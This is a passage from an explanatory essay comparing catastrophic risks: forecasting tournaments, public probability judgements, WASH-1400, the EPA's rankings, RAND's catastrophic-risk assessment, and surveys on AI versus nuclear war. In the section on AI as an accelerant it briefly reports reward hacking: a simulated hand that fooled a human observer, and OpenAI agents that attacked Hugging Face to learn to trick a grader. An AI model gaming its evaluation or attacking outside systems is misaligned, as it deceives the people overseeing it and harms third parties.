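People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of studying its risks, so a group of AI risk specialists will contain too many worried people, even if each of them reasons well. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have long considered AI one of the gravest dangers. Surveys have a similar weakness, since only about one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacts reply, and concern about the subject is a reason to reply.

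Selection can also have the opposite effect. Karger suspects that some of the most alarmed experts were too busy working to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours on forecasts. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Their absence would have left the remaining superforecasters a little more worried than superforecasters in general.

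Nuclear specialists show little sign of exaggerating the danger of a catastrophic war, since they and experts from other fields gave the same median chance of a nuclear catastrophe, 8%. The specialists gave a higher chance of extinction, 0.55% against 0.19%. The comparison is weak evidence because it included only 13 specialists.

Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not pessimistic about every risk. Because astronomers have good records of asteroids, the forecasters' temperament had less influence on their estimates.

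Forecasters' temperament seems to matter more where records are poor. People who gave a high probability for one danger tended to give high probabilities for the others, and Karger wonders whether they simply think the world is more fragile. This weakens the absolute figures, because one pessimist's forecasts for several hazards are hardly independent evidence. It affects rankings less, because a forecaster who triples every probability doesn't change the order of the hazards or the ratio between any two of them.

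### Forecasts without feedback

Three months before their tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained, but nobody will learn whether a forecast for 2100 was any good until it is too late to benefit.

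Even the outcome in 2100 would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts had judged extinction risk better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the AI experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The catastrophe forecasts are slightly easier to test, because the ratio would be 1.11 to 1 if AI caused no catastrophe by 2100.

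Superforecasters earned that title by accurately forecasting elections, prices and protests over a year or two, mostly on questions with probabilities in the middle of the range. Researchers know very little about whether the same people can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Taking the midpoint between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is not a safe compromise, because the true figure may lie outside the range of all the groups' estimates.

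### When 2% becomes one in 30 million

Several hundred members of the public, recruited online, answered questions about the same dangers. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause by then. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then asked people from the same group to estimate the chance of each danger again, this time as "1 in X". Participants first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and even less likely events. The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

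| Extinction by 2100, public's median answer | As a percentage | As odds, after familiar examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The first answer for AI implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270, although no argument about AI had changed between the two. The answers differ by a factor of roughly 600,000, while experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight.

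It isn't clear which answer to believe. Many people seem to use 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely", without clearly realizing that such a chance is thousands of times higher than that of being killed by lightning. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then the head of America's competition regulator, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If people use small percentages this way, the examples helped them say what they meant. But when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several participants picked the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as possible", in which case 1 in 30 million isn't a measured belief either.

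Familiar examples can also raise people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that researchers could find the best question format by testing several on rare events whose true frequency they know.

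At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to small probabilities, and superforecasters gave nuclear extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.001%. I would be surprised if their answers fell by a factor of 600,000. A fall by a factor of ten would still matter, and its size might differ between hazards. People who have lived with nuclear weapons all their lives may find it easier to estimate the risk from them than from an AI that does not yet exist.

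### Rough numbers or none

Karger defends collecting these forecasts despite their problems, because without them people would still use probabilities but wouldn't state them. A legislator voting on whether to regulate AI because of a danger of extinction must assume either that the danger is large enough to matter or that it isn't. Two legislators who call the risk "high" and "low" may not disagree, because one person may use "high" to mean 2% and another 40%. If they state numbers, others can ask where the numbers came from. Central banks have collected inflation forecasts for decades for much the same reason, and changes in those forecasts are informative even when the forecasts are wrong.

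Numerical forecasts also help decision-makers see when a disagreement matters. Karger advises them to test a decision with both groups' forecasts. On Charles Jones's assumptions, a 1% risk of extinction already justifies very large spending on AI safety, and a country that spends almost nothing should probably spend more whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%. If the decision changes with the forecast, the decision-maker at least learns that it depends on a guess. A permanent ban on advanced AI may well be such a decision, since it would be much easier to defend at a 3% risk than at one in 30 million.

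The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in their final answer. They apparently thought that reducing nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that additional money was needed more for reducing AI risk.

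Readers tend to remember a figure such as 2.13% and forget how it was produced. Its two decimal places make it look more precise than anyone in the tournament claimed. American intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts but made little use of them, partly because officials wanted the reasons behind a judgement and a probability alone did not provide them. A minister would be right to treat the tournament's forecasts similarly, spending more time on why the two groups disagreed about nuclear winter or the control of AI than on the medians.

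## Government assessments that set the hazards side by side

Officials who want reasons as well as probabilities can commission an assessment instead of a forecast. American agencies have used assessments to compare different kinds of hazards since the 1970s, and the problems they had that decade recurred when Congress asked for an assessment that included AI.

### Reactors and meteorites

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and calculated how many people the escaping radiation would kill. To explain the result, they drew frequency-consequence curves for reactors and for more familiar disasters.

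A frequency-consequence curve shows, for each number of deaths N,

F(N) = expected number of events per year that kill N or more people

Adding up F(N) for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected deaths per year, and the curve also shows how large the events are. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies by ten. A Pareto distribution is a straight line on these axes, and a larger exponent makes it steeper. The table gives two points from each of Rasmussen's curves for the United States, assuming 100 reactors.

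| Event | Kills 100 or more | Kills 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite strike | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| Reactor accident | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

Plane crashes that kill at least 100 people are ten times as common as earthquakes that do, but at a threshold of 1,000 deaths, earthquakes are 40 times as common. The order reverses because plane crashes become rarer much faster as the death toll rises, with a Pareto exponent of 3 between these points, compared with about 0.4 for earthquakes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the order of nuclear weapons and AI also depended on the number of deaths.

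The curves included only deaths soon after an accident, but newspapers mostly concluded that a reactor was no more dangerous than a meteorite. In the worst accident that Rasmussen's team modelled, about 3,300 people would die quickly and some 45,000 more would die of cancer over the following decades.

The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis's group reported in 1978 that fault trees were a good method and that regulators should use them more. But it couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that he had "greatly understated" their uncertainty, which he had put at a factor of five. The group cited thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a shared cause.

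A shared cause can make two safety systems much more likely to fail together. If each of two safety pumps fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both at once, such as a cable fire, both fail about once in 1,000.

In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Counting that accident, Chernobyl and Fukushima, at least five power reactors have melted down in nearly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is five times Rasmussen's estimate, although Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American ones he had studied.

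Lewis's criticism invalidates the comparison with meteorites but not every comparison in the table. If reactor accidents were 100 times as frequent as Rasmussen thought, one would kill 100 people or more about once in 1,000 years. That is 100 times as often as a meteorite would, but plane crashes on that scale would still be 500 times as common. A ranking can be correct even when the estimates are very poor if the hazards are far enough apart, but the published estimates for nuclear war and AI are too close together for that.

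### Ranking by committee

For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent nine months ranking 31 environmental problems, from radon in houses to oil spills. They had good data on few of the problems and relied mostly on their own judgement. They made separate rankings for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and damage to welfare, such as harm to property. They did not merge these rankings because they knew of no scientific way to weigh such different harms against each other. Global warming ranked near the top for ecological damage but not for cancer.

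The EPA put great effort into hazardous waste sites, which its specialists considered a medium or low risk, and little into indoor radon and global warming, which they ranked as high risks. Its priorities matched public opinion in polls more closely than they matched the specialists' rankings, largely because Congress writes environmental laws in response to public concern.

This doesn't prove that the agency was wasting its money, because the staff ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. A problem could rank low because the EPA had already spent heavily on it and succeeded, and cutting that spending might bring the problem back. The staff also ranked the problems by danger alone, which left out the cost of reducing each risk further.

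### What Congress asked for

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. The act, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than most philosophers' definition. The department had to report within a year and must report again every ten years.

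The Act requires "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk" over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It requires such estimates for each threat only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". The department must also add to federal emergency plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if several levels of infrastructure have failed at once.

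The department gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards but did not rank them. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), at the end of October, ten months after the deadline. The report carries a note that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

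The assessment is at least public. When RAND did an earlier comparison of hazards for the same department, it published the method but kept the hazard summaries in a volume the public cannot read.

### Six hazards in one table

The table shortens the summary that Willis and colleagues give.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
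| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely; over 4 °C less than 1% | Robust for the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; human behaviour makes one likelier | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, incomplete on when and where |
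| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes |

The likelihoods are in different units, but some are easy to convert. Once in 15,000 years is about 0.7% per century, and once in 10 million years is 0.001% per century. The top of RAND's range, an 80% chance of nuclear war over 100 years, corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.6% a year. That isn't far above the 1.2% that Laplace's rule gives, so the estimate is less extreme than it looks. Accepting the bottom of the range means believing that deterrence, or luck, is almost perfectly reliable.

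Multiplying the probability by the consequences in a row would be a mistake. RAND's summary lists billions of deaths and possible extinction as the most significant consequences of nuclear war, but the range from negligible to over 80% is the probability of a nuclear war occurring, and that war could be much smaller. For climate change, the "less than 1%" figure covers only warming above 4 °C, so it may make the hazard look minor. Willis and colleagues call 2 °C of warming catastrophic at a local or regional scale, though not globally.

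The table includes climate change because Willis and colleagues, unlike the organisers of the forecasting tournament, count slow harm. Besides deaths, they count damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings, so a hazard that killed relatively few people but ended orderly government everywhere could qualify as a catastrophe.

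Willis and colleagues show that some boundary is still needed by citing an alternative definition from a paper for the United Nations, which sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year and heart disease more than 20 million, so a definition meant for extraordinary events would include two common diseases. Willis and colleagues avoid this by looking for new events that could bring down civilisation, but they concede that excluding familiar causes of death may affect what governments pay attention to.

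### Why RAND did not rank by probability

Willis and colleagues explain why probabilities are not their main result. They consider the evidence too thin, because AI is new, supervolcanoes last erupted in the distant past and scientists understand rapid climate change poorly. They think asking experts in a structured way would not help enough, and they would have low confidence in probability estimates from any source for the foreseeable future. They also think one number per hazard would hide more than it revealed, because asteroids, wars and AI cause harm in such different ways.

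They instead describe how each hazard could unfold, what it would do, where people could intervene and how good the evidence is. Their example is a solar storm that destroys electric grids. Operators could shield the equipment or shut it down when warned, companies could stockpile spare transformers, and governments could store food for the months without power. An official can compare these measures without knowing how often such storms occur.

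Much of this is convincing, especially for choosing among precautions against a single hazard. It is less helpful for dividing a budget between hazards, because any division relies on probabilities, even if nobody states them. That was Ezra Karger's reason for collecting forecasts. Congress had also asked for a cumulative estimate over 30 years, without the qualification about feasibility. Willis and colleagues don't include that estimate in their list of the tasks they took on from the Act.

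Willis and colleagues chart the hazards instead of ranking them. One axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global, and the other shows the quality of the evidence for managing the risk. Neither axis shows probability. The chart splits most hazards into separate cases. AI appears once as an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and once through its effects on existing risks. They placed the cases by judgement, so the distances between cases have no exact meaning.

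The chart helps governments decide what sort of work comes next. RAND recommends plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate and research where it is poor. If research can't settle the matter, RAND recommends plans that governments can change as events unfold. Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence, which the chart shows as a low position on the evidence axis, means only that their understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

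### AI as an accelerant

Willis and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. Unlike a warhead or a virus, it does harm by changing what people and machines do, "like pouring gas on a fire". It could give a terrorist technical knowledge he lacks, or influence an important system, such as a power grid or a military command, in ways nobody intended.

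AI sometimes behaves in unintended ways because engineers train it on a measurable substitute for what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the observer. In 2026, far more capable OpenAI agents showed the same problem when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to trick an automated grader. Other failures occur when people use a system in conditions unlike those of its training, or trust its output too much to check it.

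Despite this list, Willis and colleagues found "simply inadequate evidence" that these effects would lead to a global catastrophe within the period they considered. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, when their examples of AI going wrong included ChatGPT inventing court cases that a lawyer then cited. The Act does not require another assessment until 2033. A review every ten years is ample for supervolcanoes, but the official assessment of AI will be out of date for most of that time.

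Under response and recovery, their table of remedies lists stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war and faster development of vaccines and drugs for pandemics. For AI, the entry is "not applicable" because the pathways are too uncertain. But if AI does its worst damage by making wars and pandemics more likely, the same food and medicine would also help survivors of an AI catastrophe.

### A register and a clock

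The British government's National Risk Register sets risks side by side, which RAND avoided doing. The 2025 edition, like the previous one, places each acute risk on a grid with five levels of impact and five of likelihood. The lowest likelihood level is a chance below 0.2% and the highest is a chance above 25%, over two years for malicious acts and five years for all other risks. The highest impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths in Britain.

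Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of an event that they still consider plausible. This is useful to a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare, but it has two drawbacks for comparing global catastrophes. First, officials exclude the most extreme versions before scoring, a choice Martin Weitzman thought analysts should have to justify. Second, they can assign the same level to an accident that kills 2,000 people and a plague that kills 20 million.

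The register includes a nuclear exchange by miscalculation between other countries. The government classes climate change and AI as chronic risks, long-term pressures that make floods, cyberattacks and other acute events more likely, and neither has a single place on the grid. The government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025. In effect, Britain treats carbon emissions the way RAND treats AI, as a risk that acts through other hazards.

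The Doomsday Clock, by contrast, combines the hazards into one number. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, has used the clock since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. Its board of experts considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI. In January 2026 it moved the hand from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

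AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* links that move to fear of "the incorporation of AI into nuclear decision-making", and notes that the clock stood at 12 minutes after the Cuban missile crisis. But AI was only one of several reasons for the move, and the board publishes no weights, so no one can work out how many of the four seconds are due to AI. The clock's settings also can't be read as probabilities. The hand stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban crisis. It now stands at 85 seconds, less than an eighth of the 12 minutes shown in 1963, but hardly anyone would say that nuclear war is now eight times as likely as it was then. A group of experts uses the clock to express alarm, but it doesn't help anyone choose between hazards.

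### Counting the same deaths twice

If AI causes harm through other hazards, separate rows for AI and nuclear war overlap. Willis and colleagues give the example of a leader who orders nuclear retaliation because of an AI system's false warning of an enemy strike.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear war in the next 20 years is 2% without AI, and that AI in warning systems raises it to 3%. The war would kill a billion people. AI also has a 1.5% chance of killing a billion people in some other way, such as an engineered pandemic. If we ignore the small chance that both disasters happen, expected deaths are 45 million, of which 20 million come from the risk of war without AI, 10 million from the risk of war that AI adds, and 15 million from the other AI disaster.

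| How analysts count | Nuclear war | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills the victims | 30 million | 15 million | 45 million |
| By what made the disaster happen | 20 million | 25 million | 45 million |
| Under every hazard involved | 30 million | 25 million | 55 million |
| Nuclear risk from the record before AI, and AI risk without wars | 20 million | 15 million | 35 million |

Nuclear war ranks first in the top row and AI ranks first in the second, although the facts are the same. The third row counts 10 million expected deaths twice. The last row omits them, which is the easiest mistake to make in practice. A historian who estimates the risk of nuclear war from the years since 1945 is mostly measuring a world without AI in its warning systems, and an AI specialist may reasonably leave wars to the historian. RAND's 2025 study of extinction treated nuclear warheads as one of the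 means an AI might use, which would count such a war as an AI risk.

The double count in the third row matters only if someone adds the columns. Abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent 30 million expected deaths and giving up AI would prevent 25 million, and each figure is correct for that measure alone. Doing both would prevent 45 million, not 55 million, because the extra wars can only be prevented once. A rule that kept AI out of warning systems would prevent 10 million and would probably require giving up much less than either, but a ranking of hazards would not include it.

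### How large is the overlap?

The invented numbers are based on the assumption that AI raises the risk of nuclear war by half, but whether it raises the risk at all is disputed. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could start one by worsening people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. AI Frontiers holds that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon.

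In a fault tree for accidental war, an AI system that halved the number of false alarms would still raise the risk by 50% if officers trusted it so much that they became three times as likely to believe an alarm it had passed. Slovic and Lin's argument is mainly about belief and haste, so showing that AI makes fewer mistakes than older sensors wouldn't refute it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans that offer some evidence of how people might respond to a false alarm. Some participants who were appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands of civilians came to support it as a lesser evil when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. If an AI system wrongly reported such an attack, a president would face the same choice. But the participants were members of the public answering survey questions, and a president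 would have advisers and might have other sources of information.

Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* retells a CNN investigation of a case from the spring of 2026, in which an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when an official found the error.

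This supports Slovic and Lin on trust, because the mistake looked more reliable once it was in an official format. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear war, because the boarding would have had to lead to fighting with China, and the fighting to nuclear weapons, and people could have stopped the escalation at each stage. A human check also worked, though late. CNN's sources said that errors of this kind were not uncommon, which is more worrying than the single case.

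Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, makes the broadest claim in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). She writes that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons and changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. She bases this on 18 months of meetings with officials, companies and researchers, organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The meetings could help identify where AI might enter nuclear, biological and cyber operations, but they couldn't measure how much AI has raised the chance of war.

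If warning centres reported how many false alarms they received before and after they adopted AI, and how far up the chain of command each one went, analysts could put numbers on at least the first branches of the fault tree.

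## What surveys and experiments show about public comparisons

In 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency's priorities were closer to voters' ranking of hazards than to the ranking by its own specialists. By then, researchers had spent almost twenty years studying why the two rankings differ.

### From accident statistics to questionnaires

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Americans' behavior, rather than a survey, to estimate how much risk they accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he calculated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He compared these with the benefit, measured by what people spent on the activity or earned from it. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them, and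 that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

Starr assumed that people have accepted the risks they live with. But many smokers in 1950 didn't know what cigarettes did to them, and a miner may have had no other job available. His method also needs decades of stable statistics, which nobody has for nuclear war or advanced AI. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) discusses his method and mentions surveys as the alternative.

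In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some participants judged the benefits to society and others the risk of dying. Everyone then rated each item on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can protect them, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

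Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in the nine ratings. Dread was high for risks that people feared at a gut level and expected to kill many at once. Unfamiliarity was high for risks that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. Nuclear power was at or near the top on both. The participants judged it the riskiest of the 30 items, slightly ahead of cars, which were killing about 50,000 Americans a year.

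In a follow-up study, Slovic and his colleagues asked 15 professional risk assessors to rank the same items. The assessors put nuclear power 20th. Their judgements closely followed annual deaths, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for members of the public.

The public seemed to judge nuclear power by its worst possible years, while the experts' rankings mostly followed deaths in an average year. For an average year, the public gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of any item. But when asked to imagine an especially disastrous year, about 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and a quarter expected at least 100,000. The public may have greatly overestimated the risk of such disasters, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had just withdrawn its support for the official estimate of reactor risk, so the experts' confidence wasn't well founded either.

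Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, but excluded eight for not reading the instructions. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed, but dread had become a stronger influence. Nuclear power ranked second with a score of 64, behind handguns (77) and ahead of smoking (56), although smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year.

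Neither list included nuclear weapons, climate change or AI. On Slovic's map of 81 hazards, published in *Science* in 1987, nuclear war is at the far end of the dread scale but is rated as fairly well understood. Genetic engineering was among the most unfamiliar hazards, and pollution from burning coal was much nearer the middle. On the nine scales, AI should score high for newness and scientific ignorance. Its dread score would probably depend on what people had in mind, since they use chatbots voluntarily but have no say in whether an AI agent attacks a hospital. A map of AI would therefore need several points, just as Slovic's map plots reactor accidents and medical X-rays separately.

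Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 possible developments in AI, but did not use the dread and unfamiliarity scales. Participants' overall opinion of each development depended on both its perceived risk and its perceived benefit, but more strongly on benefit.

### Three formats, three rankings

In April 2023, two pollsters asked Americans about AI and human extinction and got very different results. YouGov asked 1,000 people how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people to pick the single most likely cause, and only 4% picked AI. That September, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 3,242 people which of five threats to humanity concerned them most, and 14% chose AI (El Baz and Park, *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*).

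| Survey in 2023 | What people did | Nuclear | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Rated their concern about each threat | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities | Chose the likeliest cause of extinction | 42% | Second place | 8% | 4% |
| El Baz and Park | Chose the most concerning threat | 37% | 30% | 16% | 14% |

Nuclear weapons lead AI by a factor of 1.4 in the first row and more than 10 in the second, but both results could describe the same opinions. If everyone rates their worry about nuclear war at 8 out of 10 and about AI at 7, a rating scale shows a narrow lead for nuclear war, while a question that allows only one choice gives nuclear war 100% and AI 0%. A low share for AI on a single-choice question therefore doesn't mean people consider it harmless.

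Rankings also depend on the wording of the question. AI ranked fifth among YouGov's nine threats when people were asked how concerned they were, but seventh when they were asked how likely each was to wipe out humanity. An "act of God" rose from sixth to third. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, had earlier asked Americans about the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. On average, they thought a failure to address climate change was slightly more likely than a failure of global governance (56% against 55%), but expected the governance failure to have a greater impact. That survey described the AI risk only as "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", which could occur without any deaths.

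Open questions measure which threats come to mind, because respondents have no list to choose from. In earlier open questions cited by Rethink Priorities (2024), about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI as a threat. Researchers have to sort the answers into categories, and this can change how the threats rank. Rethink Priorities put nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in one category and war in another, so "World War Three" would not count as nuclear even if the respondent was thinking of nuclear missiles.

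Naming a specific danger also seems to create concern. YouGov found that 43% of people were concerned about human extinction in general, yet 66% were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons and 46% about extinction from AI. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers also rated a specific risk higher than the broader risk that includes it, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the pattern.

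### AI enters the top ten

Chapman University surveys Americans every year about their fears. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (Chapman University, 2025) reports that in 2025, 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing workers, 48.8% of climate change and 53.7% of Russia using nuclear weapons. The sample was 1,015 adults with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the difference between AI and climate change is too small to be meaningful.

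In the 2026 survey, two fears about AI entered the top ten: AI harming the political process (51.9%) and AI hurting the economy (49.7%). They ranked third and seventh, both ahead of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* says the margin of error makes the order of third to tenth place highly uncertain.

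The rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because the same levels of fear would have placed the new AI items only 13th and 17th in 2025. They ranked higher in 2026 because people reported less fear of many other things, including corrupt officials, which fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. Chapman had also hired a different polling organisation, which may have affected the answers. The researchers had added questions about AI, while the older item on jobs stayed outside the top ten. None of these AI items mentions extinction, so the survey doesn't show that Americans now fear an AI catastrophe more than a nuclear one.

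Fear of another world war rose from sixth place to second, at 58%. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that Christopher Bader, one of the survey's leaders, links this to the conflict with Iran. He may be right, but the figure rose by less than three points, and most of the change in rank came from a drop in other fears.

People who use AI at least weekly were less afraid of what it might do to politics than people who never use it (46% against 55%). In 2023, YouGov found the opposite pattern for extinction, with 63% of frequent users concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and their frequent users were different too. Those in April 2023 were early adopters and probably younger than average, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry that AI would end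 humanity. Neither survey shows that using AI makes people more or less afraid.

Chapman interviewed its 1,221 participants in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A Politico poll from mid-September asked directly about AI destroying humanity. According to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, 17% of Americans considered this almost certain and another 20% saw a significant risk. The Russian site took these figures from the news agency TASS, so they need checking against the original. The figures also cover only AI, and YouGov's results show that such ratings can be high for almost any named threat.

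### "It's not nuclear war bad"

The 2023 statement on extinction risk compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David Moss, 2023) reports a Rethink Priorities poll of about 2,400 US adults, in which 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* classifies the comments of the 31% who disagreed, just over 300 people. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet, and about 9% thought people would always control it.

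Many people who disagreed with the statement were rejecting the comparison rather than concern about AI. Someone who says "It's not nuclear war bad" could still want strict laws. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% versus 28%).

Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with better-known threats might provoke a backlash, but its data can't confirm this because all participants read the same sentence, which mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show half the participants a version without those threats.

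### Testing advice on comparisons

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that sorted risk comparisons into five classes, from most to least acceptable to the public. The best compared a risk with the same risk at another time, or with an official standard. The worst compared unrelated risks, such as living near a factory and smoking, which tends to annoy people because it suggests that anyone who accepts one risk must accept the other. By this ranking, comparing AI with nuclear war is among the worst choices, while comparing this year's AI models with last year's is among the best.

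In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the manual's advice. The manual illustrated its classes with 14 statements that a manager might make about a plant handling ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. Roth's team asked four groups how acceptable each statement was. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

This doesn't prove the manual wrong. The participants read about an imaginary plant and had no reason to distrust its manager, whereas the manual was for managers who face worried neighbours. Each class of comparison also had only a few examples, so the wording of a single statement could matter as much as the class. But the experiment shows that experienced advisers can't simply predict which comparisons people will accept. Advice on how to talk about AI and nuclear war needs the same kind of test.

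### When large numbers stop registering

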